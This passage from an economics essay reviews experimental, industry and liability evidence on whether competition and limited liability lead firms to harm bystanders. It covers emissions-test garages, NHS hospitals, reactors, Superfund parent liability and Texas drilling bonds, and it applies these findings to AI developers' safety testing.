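The fall in price is weak evidence for this, because nine sellers competing for seven buyers would push down the price of almost anything. *Where to Look for the Morals in Markets?* (Sutter, Huber and colleagues, 2016) compared markets in which each deal cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine with markets in which deals harmed nobody. People traded less when deals cancelled donations, but prices hardly differed and depended mainly on the number of buyers and sellers. People who object to a trade stay out, and those who remain bargain as usual. The harm to the children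 also depends on the number of deals, not the price.

The larger objection is that people who decided alone chose once, whereas the pairs bargained ten times. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition in an experiment with 666 participants in Zurich. Participants could take a share of 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. (In a separate group, 61 of 62 people expected most others to call taking the money socially inappropriate.) The table shows how many participants would accept 10 francs or less.

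| | One decision | Ten decisions, counting each person's lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining with a partner | 42% | 75% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one reproduces the gap that Falk and Szech found. But most of that gap comes from the ten decisions, and bargaining adds almost nothing. The remaining gap of about 5 points in the right-hand column could easily be chance. With around 100 people behind each figure, the experiment could not have detected a small effect. Using each person's middle price instead of their lowest makes both figures in that column 57 per cent.

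Part of the effect of repetition therefore arises because a person with ten chances to give in is more likely to do so at least once. For a firm, though, the lowest price may be the right measure. A company decides many times whether to run a test or wait another week, and if one lapse is enough to cause a disaster, its usual standard of care will do little to protect the neighbours.

The left-hand column matters as much for the claim about third parties. In the laboratory, about two in five people would let a stranger go without surgery for 10 francs or less even without a market or a rival, much as a monopolist can be careless about safety without competitors.

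### If I don't do it, someone else will

In a two-person market, a trader who turns down a deal saves the patient. A firm that makes solvents in a competitive industry can't protect its neighbours by turning down a sale, because the customer can go to a rival and the neighbours will breathe the same fumes. Economists call the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" the replacement excuse.

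*The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) studied whether people use this excuse to justify selfish choices. A 2017 version of the paper reported that participants did not use the excuse if a social norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to use it if there was no norm. The published article is more cautious, calling the data "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. A later conference abstract, *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, classifies these experiments as conducted outside a market.

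Giorgia Romagnoli of the University of Amsterdam presented a laboratory market experiment in a seminar at the University of Bologna. She and her co-authors compared markets in which each person can trade a single unit with markets in which people can trade many. If everyone has one unit, a person who stays out usually prevents a trade. If the others can trade more, one of them can make that trade instead. Moral restraint disappeared completely in the multi-unit markets but not in the single-unit ones, mainly because of the replacement excuse that someone else would make the trade anyway. Participants also came to believe that other people were less moral than they really were, and some of the effect lasted after the market closed.

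If this result holds up, it changes how to interpret the Zurich experiment. Being one of many interchangeable sellers may greatly weaken people's scruples, while bargaining with a single partner may not weaken them at all. Sellers who say that their refusal would change nothing are also sometimes right. In that case refusing loses them money without helping anybody, so appeals to individual conscience will achieve less than a charge or a rule that applies to every seller.

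Norms may protect the potential victims of AI developers less than they protected the leprosy patients. Almost all the participants in Zurich knew that others would disapprove of taking the money. There is no such agreement about releasing a model that some experts think has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and others think is safe, and the earlier version of Bartling and Özdemir's work suggests that the excuse has more force when people lack a shared norm.

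### Buyers who pay extra to spare a stranger

Unlike the solvent market in the economic models, the mouse markets had no costlier way of making the product. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) added one. Firms in its laboratory market could produce cheaply and cause a loss to third parties, or spend more and reduce the loss. In Switzerland, many consumers kept paying a premium for the less harmful product, and many firms kept making it. If buyers had looked only at price, the cheap method would have taken the whole market.

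In a 2013 version of the study, Bartling and Weber reported that the result generally held when more sellers competed and when buyers knew less about the products. This seems to conflict with the results from the multi-unit markets, but the buyers' position was different. A buyer who pays extra makes one purchase less harmful whatever other people do, so the excuse that someone else would cause the harm anyway is less persuasive to them than to a trader who merely stays out.

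How well buyers protect third parties varies between countries and with income. Swiss and Chinese participants showed the same concern for others when they decided outside a market, but harmful production was significantly more common in the Chinese markets. In both countries, people cared less about third parties as market consumers than when they made a similar choice alone, although a seminar abstract from the Tinbergen Institute describes this gap as much smaller in Switzerland. Bartling, Valero and Weber found that raising consumers' incomes in the laboratory increased the share of responsible purchases.

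So a firm charging $60 for a safe solvent would keep some customers if a rival charged $50, rather than losing all of them as the models predict. But the neighbours would still breathe the fumes from the solvent that the rival's customers bought.

In *Market Design and Moral Behavior* (2016), Kirchler, Sutter and colleagues found that the threat of a monetary punishment improved moral behaviour both in a market and among people deciding alone. Getting participants more involved with the thing they were trading had no effect in either setting.

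### Forty-five designs for one question

A single experiment can mislead because its result depends on design choices that other researchers would have made differently. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore asked research teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Ninety-five teams submitted designs, the organisers drew 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. The organisers then assigned 18,123 participants at random, about 400 to each design, where one group competed and the other did not.

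On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval, 0.027 to 0.144). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a typical competitor behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile of those who did not compete. The gap that Falk and Szech reported between deciding alone and bargaining is roughly 0.6 standard deviations by the usual conversion, or about seven times as large.

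Results differed between designs by more than chance can explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies across designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, twice the average effect. On these figures, about three designs in ten would show that competition improves behaviour, even with unlimited participants. The half of the designs that other teams rated highest gave no clear evidence of harm from competition. Four designs in which the two groups dropped out at different rates inflated the average, and allowing for them lowers it to 0.066.

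These 45 experimental designs are the best evidence that competition does little to corrupt people in general, but they are weaker evidence about harm to bystanders. Twenty-three of them measured cheating. In one, people earned 10 pence for each puzzle they reported solving, and in the competitive version anyone who reported more than a randomly chosen rival earned another 70 pence. Lying did not harm anyone outside the experiment. Nine more designs measured generosity towards other participants, and nine measured donations to charity. Most of the 45 therefore have little in common with a market in which a trade harms an outsider.

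### From a mouse to a rare disaster

In several of the best-known experiments, a trade cancels help that the victim would otherwise have received. Falk and Szech's mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the experimenters bought the ones that participants spared. In the experiments with the measles vaccines and leprosy operations, a deal likewise cancelled a donation. Most people think it is worse to poison a neighbour than to withhold a donation, so these figures may overstate how many would injure someone directly.

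The small stakes probably have the opposite effect. When the most that participants in Zurich could take rose from 10 francs to 20 and the harm stayed the same, the share of people deciding alone who would take the money rose from 41 to 62 per cent. A firm in a race for a new technology may stand to gain billions, but the harm it risks is also far larger, and a 20-franc choice cannot show the combined effect.

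A deeper problem is that everyone in these experiments knew that a deal would kill a particular mouse or deprive a patient of an operation. A company that skips a safety test usually harms nobody, and if a disaster follows years later, the managers responsible may have left. Managers can also sincerely believe that the danger is negligible. Where sellers are replaceable, the market goes to the least scrupulous, but when the risk is disputed it may equally go to the most optimistic, so a kind but mistaken manager could do as much damage as a callous one.

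Companies also differ from students trading anonymously, in ways that could make them more or less careful. Lawsuits, inspectors and a reputation to protect should make a company more careful. But a company also divides decisions among many people, each of whom can feel only slightly responsible, and it answers to shareholders who never see the neighbours. Kirchler and his co-authors found that removing anonymity had different effects in markets and among people deciding alone, so the effect of even that one difference is hard to predict.

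These experiments support part of the claim about third parties. Many people will accept money for a harm that falls on someone else, and competition seems to make this worse mainly when each seller can point to another who would take the deal. None of the experiments tested whether competition endangers bystanders more than customers. An experimenter could do so by varying the number of sellers and having the same cheap product harm its buyer in some markets and a stranger in others.

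## Industry studies: competition and safety, by who gets hurt

Economists have measured how competition affects safety in several industries, which differ in who gets hurt when a firm cuts corners. None of these studies compares harm to customers with harm to strangers within one industry, so the comparison has to be made across industries that also differ in other ways. For each industry, it helps to ask whether the harm fell on the customer or on somebody else, and whether the customer could see it.

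### Garages that passed dirty cars

New York State requires car owners to have their exhaust systems tested by private garages, dealers and petrol stations that it licenses. It fixes the price of the test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage that passes a car that should have failed saves the owner a repair bill and keeps a customer. The harm falls on third parties who breathe the exhaust.

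In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined whether garages with more competitors nearby were more lenient, using 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. For each garage they counted the others within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. They then compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the year and neighbourhood.

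Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Since 7 per cent of cars failed, this means that about one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first rival seems to have about three times the average effect.

Garages have a financial motive to pass cars that should fail. An owner whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year, and the test fee, $11 or $27, is the smallest part of what a garage earns from a regular customer. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of such bills as gross margin. Failing such a car could therefore put about $1,100 a year at risk.

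A high pass rate does not prove cheating, since garages may cluster in places where people look after their cars. The best evidence against that explanation is that each extra rival raised the pass rate of cars of model year 2000 or older by 0.25 percentage points but had no effect on that of newer cars. One way of cheating worked better on the older cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault records, for example by disconnecting the battery, but the car's computer then shows some of its self-checks as incomplete until somebody has driven it for a while. The state let the older cars take the test with two incomplete checks, and newer cars with only one. Better maintenance in districts with more garages would probably have raised the pass rate of newer cars too.

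Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that have no customers to lose because they test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities. Pass rates at these stations did not rise with the number of garages nearby, and the estimates imply that they fell. Among stations open to the public, new ones responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Rivals made no clear difference to the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around.

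The study still has weaknesses. Nobody assigned rivals to garages at random, and Bennett and colleagues say that they cannot definitively call the relationship causal. They inferred fraud from pass rates and did not measure any exhaust. Their estimate of the pollution is shakier than their estimate of the cheating. They calculate that rivalry produced at least 39,000 wrongful passes over the four years, and that the extra emissions equalled those of a million more cars. This assumes that each wrongly passed car pollutes 20 times as much as an average one, which is true of the worst 1 per cent of cars and probably not of every car with a failed sensor. (Even then, 39,000 times 20 is 780,000.)

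Those 39,000 passes are also a small part of the problem. Earlier studies of an older tailpipe test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. If the rate was still similar, close rivals accounted for between 2 and 8 per cent of the cheating. The true share is probably higher, because the newer test is harder to fake and drivers will go further than two blocks for a lenient garage. But much of the cheating probably had little to do with nearby rivals. New York revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 in 2010, under 2 per cent of its stations, so a garage could expect little penalty for the harm it caused, whether or not it had rivals nearby.

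The garages are more like an inspector whom the inspected party pays and can replace than like a careless manufacturer. Bennett and colleagues compare them to credit rating agencies. When a third agency entered the market, ratings went up, which pleased the companies that paid for them and gave investors worse information. The closest parallel in AI would be an outside firm that a developer hires to test its models, if the developer could switch to a more lenient one.

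### Hospitals that competed on price

England's National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge, mostly in public hospitals. In 1991 the government made these hospitals compete for contracts with the local bodies that bought care for patients. It promoted this internal market until 1995, played it down for two years and discouraged it after 1997. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) uses these policy changes to study the effect of competition on deaths. It counts the rivals within a 30-minute drive of each hospital, then compares the share of heart attack patients who died in areas with many rivals with the share in areas with few.

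Death rates were higher where hospitals had more competitors. The gap was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest, so a permanent feature of crowded areas is a less likely explanation. Over the whole period, the extra deaths associated with competition outnumbered the lives that better medical technology saved.

The later journal version, Propper, Burgess and Gossage's *Competition and quality*, explains how this could happen. In the 1990s, hospitals competed mainly on price. Buyers could see prices and waiting lists, but had little way of knowing how many heart attack patients a hospital lost. Hospitals in competitive areas cut waiting times but let the care that buyers couldn't see get worse, and heart attack deaths rose.

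Propper and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their result. Heart attack patients arrive by ambulance and do not choose a hospital, so a hospital loses little business by neglecting them. Hospitals might have neglected these patients while improving services for those they could lose to competitors. If so, competition could have raised quality overall even though it harmed heart attack patients.

These patients are hard to classify. They count as the hospital's customers because they used it, but somebody else chose it and paid the bill. In practice they had about as much influence over the hospital as neighbours have over a solvent plant.

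### Hospitals that competed for patients

The next reform ended competition on price. In 2003 the NHS began paying hospitals a set amount based on each patient's diagnosis, and from 2006 patients who needed planned treatment could choose between at least four providers. A website showed them each hospital's distance and waiting time. Hospitals could no longer win business by charging less, so in theory they had to compete on quality.

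*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals that had many competitors nearby with hospitals that had few, before and after patients could choose their hospital. According to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), survival 30 days after a heart attack was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least. Hospitals with more rivals did not spend detectably more. Gaynor and his co-authors put the benefit at about $479 million a year, valuing each extra year of life at $100,000. Patients also moved towards hospitals with shorter waits, fewer infections and better heart attack survival, so they could apparently tell better hospitals from worse ones.

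*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), by Cooper and colleagues, used data on individual patients and found an effect in the same direction. After 2006, heart attack deaths fell faster in more competitive areas.

If both sets of studies are right, competition between hospitals in the same health service increased deaths when they competed on price and reduced deaths when prices were fixed. Since the patients were of the same kind in both cases, this would be strong evidence that visibility and price determine whether competition harms or protects patients. But the finding that competition reduced deaths under fixed prices is disputed.

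Gravelle, Moscelli and colleagues (2014), in *Patient choice and the effects of hospital market structure on mortality*, point out that if death rates improve more in competitive areas, competition may have begun to help patients, or it may only have become less harmful. In an invented example, 12 per cent of heart attack patients die at a hospital with many rivals and 10 per cent at one with none. A few years later, the figures are 9 and 8 per cent. The hospital with rivals has improved more but still has the higher death rate.

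Gravelle and colleagues followed patients with heart attacks, hip fractures and strokes from 2002/3 to 2010/11 and estimated the effect of rivals in each year. At the start, hospitals with more rivals within 30 kilometres had higher death rates for heart attacks and hip fractures. The difference shrank over the period, but it was already shrinking before patients gained the right to choose in 2006, and there was no obvious break at that point. For strokes, the number of rivals made no difference in any year. Gaynor and his co-authors used data from only two years, 2003/4 and 2007/8, so they could not tell when the change began.

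The findings of Gravelle and colleagues have a weakness too, because they depend partly on which ages are counted. When the researchers included all heart attack patients over 35, the effects of rivals on deaths were too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that the harm from rivalry faded through a combination of policies, including the growing share of hospital income that came from set prices instead of negotiated budgets. If they are right, the original explanation was correct that fixing prices helped, but not that giving patients a choice did.

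Fixed prices can also give hospitals a reason to lower quality. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS*, studied planned operations, for which patients do choose their hospital. After the choice reform, public hospitals with more rivals lowered quality and lengthened waits for hip and knee replacements. The researchers think the likely reason is that the set price meant larger losses on these operations. If the NHS pays £5,000 for an operation that costs the hospital £5,500, the hospital loses £500 on each additional patient, so it has a reason to avoid attracting patients through a good reputation for hips.

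Gravelle and colleagues review evidence from American hospitals, which is just as mixed. Some studies found fewer heart attack deaths in competitive markets, one found no effect on deaths, and one found that competition reduced deaths among patients with some kinds of insurance and raised them among others. Competition's effect on a patient seems to depend on whether the hospital earns money by treating that patient well.

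### Reactors and airlines

A serious nuclear accident would hurt a whole region, but federal law limits what the reactor's owner would have to pay. When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold many of their reactors to independent companies whose income depends on the price of power. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compares the reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. Safety did not get worse at the reactors that were sold, and on some measures it improved.

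The probable reason is that an unsafe reactor is likely to be shut down, which loses its owner money. A reactor costs a great deal to build and little to run, so its owner wants it running all the time. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling its power at $40 a megawatt-hour brings in $960,000 a day, and that income stops as soon as a fault makes the operators or the regulator shut it down. The owner's wish to avoid shutdowns also protects the neighbours, although the owner may never think about them. Much of the cost of bad maintenance therefore falls on the owner long before anyone outside the plant is hurt.

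This protects the neighbours only against faults that stop production. It does not protect them against a danger that leaves the plant running normally until the day it fails, and researchers could not detect such a danger in the safety records. Suppose a sale doubled the chance of a meltdown from 1 to 2 in 100,000 per reactor per year. Over ten years at 50 reactors, the chance of even one meltdown would rise from 0.5 to 1 per cent, so researchers would almost certainly see none either way. Hausman's finding is therefore much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes than about ordinary operating safety.

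In aviation, the people at risk are mostly customers, who would pay a lot to avoid a crash. Yet Nancy Rose, in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), found that American airlines with lower profits had more accidents and incidents, particularly among smaller carriers. Passengers cannot inspect an engine, so an airline that is short of money can postpone maintenance without immediately losing bookings. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a firm with thin margins has little future profit to lose by cheating. But the study is only indirect evidence about competition, because an airline can also lose money when fuel is expensive or its management is poor, even if the number of rivals stays the same.

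### Who was hurt, and what the buyer could see

| Setting | Who bore most of the harm | What the buyer could see | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests, fixed price | People who breathe the air | The pass certificate, which the buyer wanted | More rivals, more wrongful passes |
| English hospitals in the 1990s, price negotiated | Patients | Price and waiting time | More rivals, more heart attack deaths |
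| English hospitals after 2006, fixed price | Patients | Waits and some signs of quality | Disputed for heart attacks; more rivals, worse hip and knee care |
| Reactors sold to independent owners | Neighbours, in a serious accident | Nothing about safety, only power | No worse, and better on some measures |
| Airlines with low profits | Passengers | Very little about maintenance | More accidents |

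The garages support the claim under test, more clearly so when compared with the hospitals after 2006. In both cases the government fixed the price, so firms competed on what customers noticed and liked. Competition among garages gave car owners more of a result that they liked but that harmed other people. The more favourable hospital studies found that competition gave patients the shorter waits and better survival rates they wanted.

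Commercial pressure can harm customers as well as strangers. As far as the evidence goes, it increased the harm to hospital patients in the 1990s and to airline passengers. Being a customer gives a person little more protection than being a neighbour if buyers cannot see a danger or if somebody else does the buying, so in those cases the visibility of the danger matters more than who is hurt.

The reactors are an exception in the other direction, since the potential victims were strangers and competition did them no measurable harm. Both exceptions make sense if what matters is how much of the cost of harm falls on the firm, so the claim holds up better when it refers to that share than when it refers to third parties. But this wording also makes the claim easier to defend after the fact, because one can nearly always find a reason why a well-behaved firm bore the cost. The New York study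 is less open to this complaint, since the roles of its fleet stations and older cars were predictable before anyone looked at the results.

The evidence also varies in quality. The effect of competition on garages is small and well measured. The hospital results depend on the period, the illness and the patients' ages. The reactor and airline studies do not measure the number of competitors.

### What is known about AI companies

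For frontier AI, the evidence consists of company announcements and news reports. In February 2026 Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises to have as its models become more capable. The old version included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the new version dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

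Anthropic's policy makes a pause depend on the position of its rivals, which matters because the company presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. The policy is close to what models of a race predict, since a company loses least by being cautious when its rivals are far behind.

But the change is weak evidence that safety has fallen, because nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge or whether it will test its models any less under the new policy. There is also a respectable argument for the change, a version of the replacement excuse. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, the public may face almost the same danger from a less careful company.

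Measuring the effect of rivalry on safety would be much harder for AI than for garages. Bennett and his co-authors could make thousands of comparisons between stations with a competitor across the street and stations with none for miles. There are only a handful of frontier developers, they all face the same competitors at the same time, and each releases a few major models a year. A useful start would be a public record of how many days each developer spent testing a model before release, how many people and how much computing power it assigned to the work, and whether it expected a rival's launch. Researchers could then see whether developers test for less time when a rival is close to launching.

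They would also need to separate the kinds of safety. Customers notice when a model invents facts, but they are much less likely to notice whether the company checked if the model could help someone attack a power grid. Some customers may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, as New York's drivers preferred garages that failed fewer cars.

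## Natural experiments on liability: what firms do when they cannot be made to pay

When a court or legislature changes what some firms owe their victims, and those firms go on making the same things with the same equipment, economists can compare them with firms the change did not affect. They call such a change a natural experiment. It allows a cleaner test of how much depends on who pays for the harm than comparing garages, hospitals and reactors, which differ in too many other ways. Two American examples are a Supreme Court ruling that shielded parent companies from clean-up costs and a Texas rule that made oil and gas drillers guarantee that they would pay theirs.

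### Two rules for making firms pay

A firm under strict liability pays for all the harm it causes, while a firm under negligence pays only if it fell short of the court's standard of care. Both rules can lead firms to take the right amount of care. In Shavell's example, where an accident causes a loss of 100 and moderate care is best, a firm under strict liability expects to pay 13 in total if it takes moderate care and 15 if it takes none. Under negligence, with the standard set at moderate care, a firm that takes no care still expects to pay 15, but one that meets the standard pays 3 for its care and owes no damages.

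The rules differ in who bears the cost of the accidents that still happen, which averages 10. The firm bears it under strict liability, and the victims bear it under negligence. Suppose the activity earns the firm 8 before the costs of care and accidents. Those costs total 13, so society loses 5. Under strict liability the firm would bear that loss itself and would stay out of the business. Under negligence it would pay only the 3 for care, keep 5 and go ahead, so even an industry of careful firms can do too much of a dangerous activity.

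Under both strict liability and negligence, courts have to establish who caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence they must also decide which precautions were worth taking and whether the firm took them, which is hard when the technology is new. Neither rule works unless the victims sue and the firm can pay.

### A firm can lose only what it has

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what happens when the firm cannot pay. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes them liable for $30,000, because they lose everything in both cases. A firm under strict liability therefore weighs

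probability of harm × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

Suppose a plant has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1,000 million of harm, an average cost to society of $10 million a year. If the firm that owns it has assets of $100 million, it counts only $1 million of that cost, or a tenth. It will turn down a safety system that costs $5 million a year and would remove the danger, even though the system would save society twice what it costs.

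Limited assets affect which businesses a firm enters as well as how much care it takes. In Shavell's example, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage because the utility has only $100 million to lose. Limited assets can also remove a firm's reason to make a disaster smaller. Equipment that limited the damage at the plant to $300 million would save society $7 million a year but save the utility nothing, because an accident would still ruin it.

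When a firm's assets are too small to cover the harm it might cause, negligence preserves more of its incentive to take care than strict liability does, because taking care removes its liability entirely rather than only making it less likely. The table applies both rules to the earlier example, in which the loss is 100. Each figure is the firm's expected cost, including what it spends on care.

| Firm's assets | Strict liability, no care | Strict liability, moderate care | Negligence, no care | Negligence, moderate care |
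|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 13 | 15 | 3 |
| 40 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |

A firm with assets of 40 takes care under negligence but not under strict liability, and a firm with assets of 10 takes care under neither. Under a negligence rule, the firm whose plant might cause $1,000 million of harm would spend up to $1 million a year to meet the court's standard, but removing the danger would be worth $10 million a year.

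Such a firm has little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for full cover would be $10 million a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the firm would never have had to bear. Shavell shows that firms which care only about average profit will buy no cover if their assets are smaller than the harm, and that risk-averse firms will buy none if their assets are small enough.

The economist T. Randolph Beard argued in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) that a firm at risk of bankruptcy may also spend too much on precautions. When a firm goes bankrupt, its victims get whatever is left, so any money it has already spent on care reduces their compensation, and they end up paying for part of the precaution. Suppose a firm with $100 million has an even chance of causing $110 million of harm, and a $15 million precaution would cut that chance to 40 per cent. The precaution prevents only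 $11 million of expected harm, which is less than it costs. But the firm can expect to keep $51 million with it (60 per cent of $85 million) and only $50 million without it (half of $100 million), so the firm buys it.

For rare disasters this subsidy is tiny. If the chance of ruin is 1 per cent, a dollar spent on care costs the firm about 99 cents. Each dollar of harm prevented at the $1,000 million plant is worth only 10 cents to the firm, so the lack of assets matters far more than the subsidy. The subsidy does complicate the choice between strict liability and negligence. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, concludes that when care costs money, strict liability induces more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. A likely reason is that a careful firm under negligence owes its victims nothing, so they bear none of the cost of its precautions.

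### When the Supreme Court shielded parent companies

One remedy Shavell discusses is to extend liability to other parties that have money and some control over the firm that did the harm, most obviously a parent company. In 1998 the US Supreme Court removed part of this remedy. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) measured how subsidiaries responded.

The case concerned the Superfund law of 1980, under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, even after the sites have closed. A clean-up costs $43 million on average, which can bankrupt a company. Normally, a parent company does not have to pay debts that its subsidiary cannot. But federal appeal courts in regions with about half of the plants in the study had held parents liable as "operators" if they controlled the subsidiary or, in some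 places, if they only had the power to control it. Courts in the other regions made a parent pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests. A parent company could still be liable if it ran the polluting plant itself, but no longer for appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budgets. The ruling therefore gave parent companies new protection in the regions that had used the broader tests and changed little in the others.

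Akey and Appel compared the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using the toxic release reports that plants must send to the EPA. Their sample covers 6,953 parent corporations with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants that released the same chemicals, so a parent's change of strategy or a fall in the use of one chemical should not distort the result.

In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants' ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 per cent relative to that of other plants. At plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17 per cent. Releases of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as releases of other chemicals. Plants with no parent company showed no change, which makes it unlikely that an economic boom or a shift in local attitudes caused the increase.

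The plants polluted more even though their output and employment hardly changed. They made 15 to 17 per cent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment. The effect came mainly from subsidiaries with weak finances, and from parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental debts. This fits the judgment-proof arithmetic, because a parent's protection is worth something only if the subsidiary may be unable to pay.

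The estimate is less precise than the number of plants suggests, because the law varied between only eleven court regions. The result still holds when Akey and Appel leave out any one region. Nearly 85 per cent of the records show no ground pollution, so the percentage depends partly on how the calculation treats zeros. The plants report their own releases, and the EPA audits some of them.

The increase was 5 to 9 per cent even though the subsidiaries were as liable as before and a separate federal law still regulated waste at working plants. The study measures the effect of removing only one layer of liability, so it provides little evidence about an industry with none.

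Akey and Appel also cite a 2002 study by Alberini and Austin that associates strict liability with fewer environmental accidents. But they cite Shapira and Zingales too, who argued in 2017 that firms are well aware of their legal liability for pollution and may pollute anyway.

### When Texas made drillers guarantee the clean-up

An unplugged oil or gas well can contaminate groundwater for years after it stops producing. If its owner has gone bankrupt, it becomes an orphan well, and the public pays to plug it or lives with the contamination. Many Texas drillers are very small. Among the 8,235 operators producing between 1996 and 2002, a fifth had annual revenues under about $27,000 and four-fifths under about $1.05 million, according to the online appendix to Boomhower's 2019 study.

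In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to obtain a bond, a private guarantee that covers environmental damage if the driller doesn't pay for it. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set the price based on the driller's ability to cover its environmental costs and its safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's staggered introduction as a natural experiment. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose to go last, and firms with early months were similar to those with late ones.

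The table gives Boomhower's estimates of a firm's chance of leaving the industry in the year before the rule took effect and in the year the state phased it in.

| Size of firm | Year before | Phase-in year |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Smaller firms were more likely to leave, except that the exit rate rose slightly more in the second fifth. The largest firms did not react, presumably because they could already pay for any damage they might do and a bond cost them little. The exit rate of the smallest firms had been only 10 per cent a year earlier, so some of them may have left as soon as the law passed.

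The environmental record also improved. After the rule, firms leaving the industry orphaned about 0.025 wells for every lease they had operated, down from about 0.08. In total, they orphaned about 3 wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of the state's drilling rules fell by about 23 per cent. Water protection improved among small drillers, with no meaningful change among large ones.

Much of this came from a change in who was drilling. The American Economic Association notes that the firms with the worst environmental records left and that larger, more law-abiding firms took over production. Boomhower found that leases were unusually likely to change hands in the month of a firm's deadline and the two months before it, which suggests that many owners sold their wells instead of buying a bond. This is almost the opposite of what happened after the Bestfoods ruling, when the same plants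 made the same amount with less care. Shavell's model allows for both, since limited assets can lead firms to take too little care and can also bring in firms that should not be in the business.

Some of the drillers who left may have been harmless. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that rules of this kind can keep out worthwhile activities by people with little money. His earlier paper describes a chemical plant that could cause damage of several million dollars but whose expected harm was only $100,000. Its owner might be willing to pay that much but not have $2 million. An insurer can solve this problem by charging for the expected harm and covering the rest, provided that it can tell careful firms from careless ones. If it can't, compulsory insurance may make firms less careful, because they no longer risk their own money. Texas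 insurers could look at a driller's past violations, which probably explains much of the rule's success. The production that disappeared was mostly expensive to extract, and Boomhower thinks it may have cost society more than it was worth.

### Selling the danger to someone poorer

A bond restores a firm's incentive to pay for cleanup only up to the bond's value. If plugging a firm's wells would cost $1 million and its bond is $100,000, the firm saves $900,000 by going bankrupt. Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure*, a campaign group's report on the largest oil and gas bankruptcies of 2018 to 2020, found that the companies had $281 million in bonds, less than a fifth of the $1.6 billion they estimated they owed in environmental liabilities.

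Rich firms can also avoid the cost by selling their old wells. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) summarises a working paper, co-authored by Catherine Hausman, on transfers of wells in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania. The working paper found that large companies pass low-value wells to companies with fewer wells and lower profits, and that these transfers are associated with greater environmental risk. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes a company called Remnant, which took over several hundred ageing wells starting in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years.

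In 1990 Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins argued, as Akey and Appel report, that the risk of very large liabilities encourages a company to hand the dangerous stages of its production to separate firms. Hazardous industries would then fill up with small companies that have little to lose. A count of small firms in those industries could not by itself prove this, since some dangerous work may suit small firms for other reasons. They may be better at running old wells cheaply, for example, and the Ford School's summary allows that transferring wells to them may save some money. The Texas evidence is stronger because the smallest drillers left in large numbers as soon as they had to guarantee their debts.

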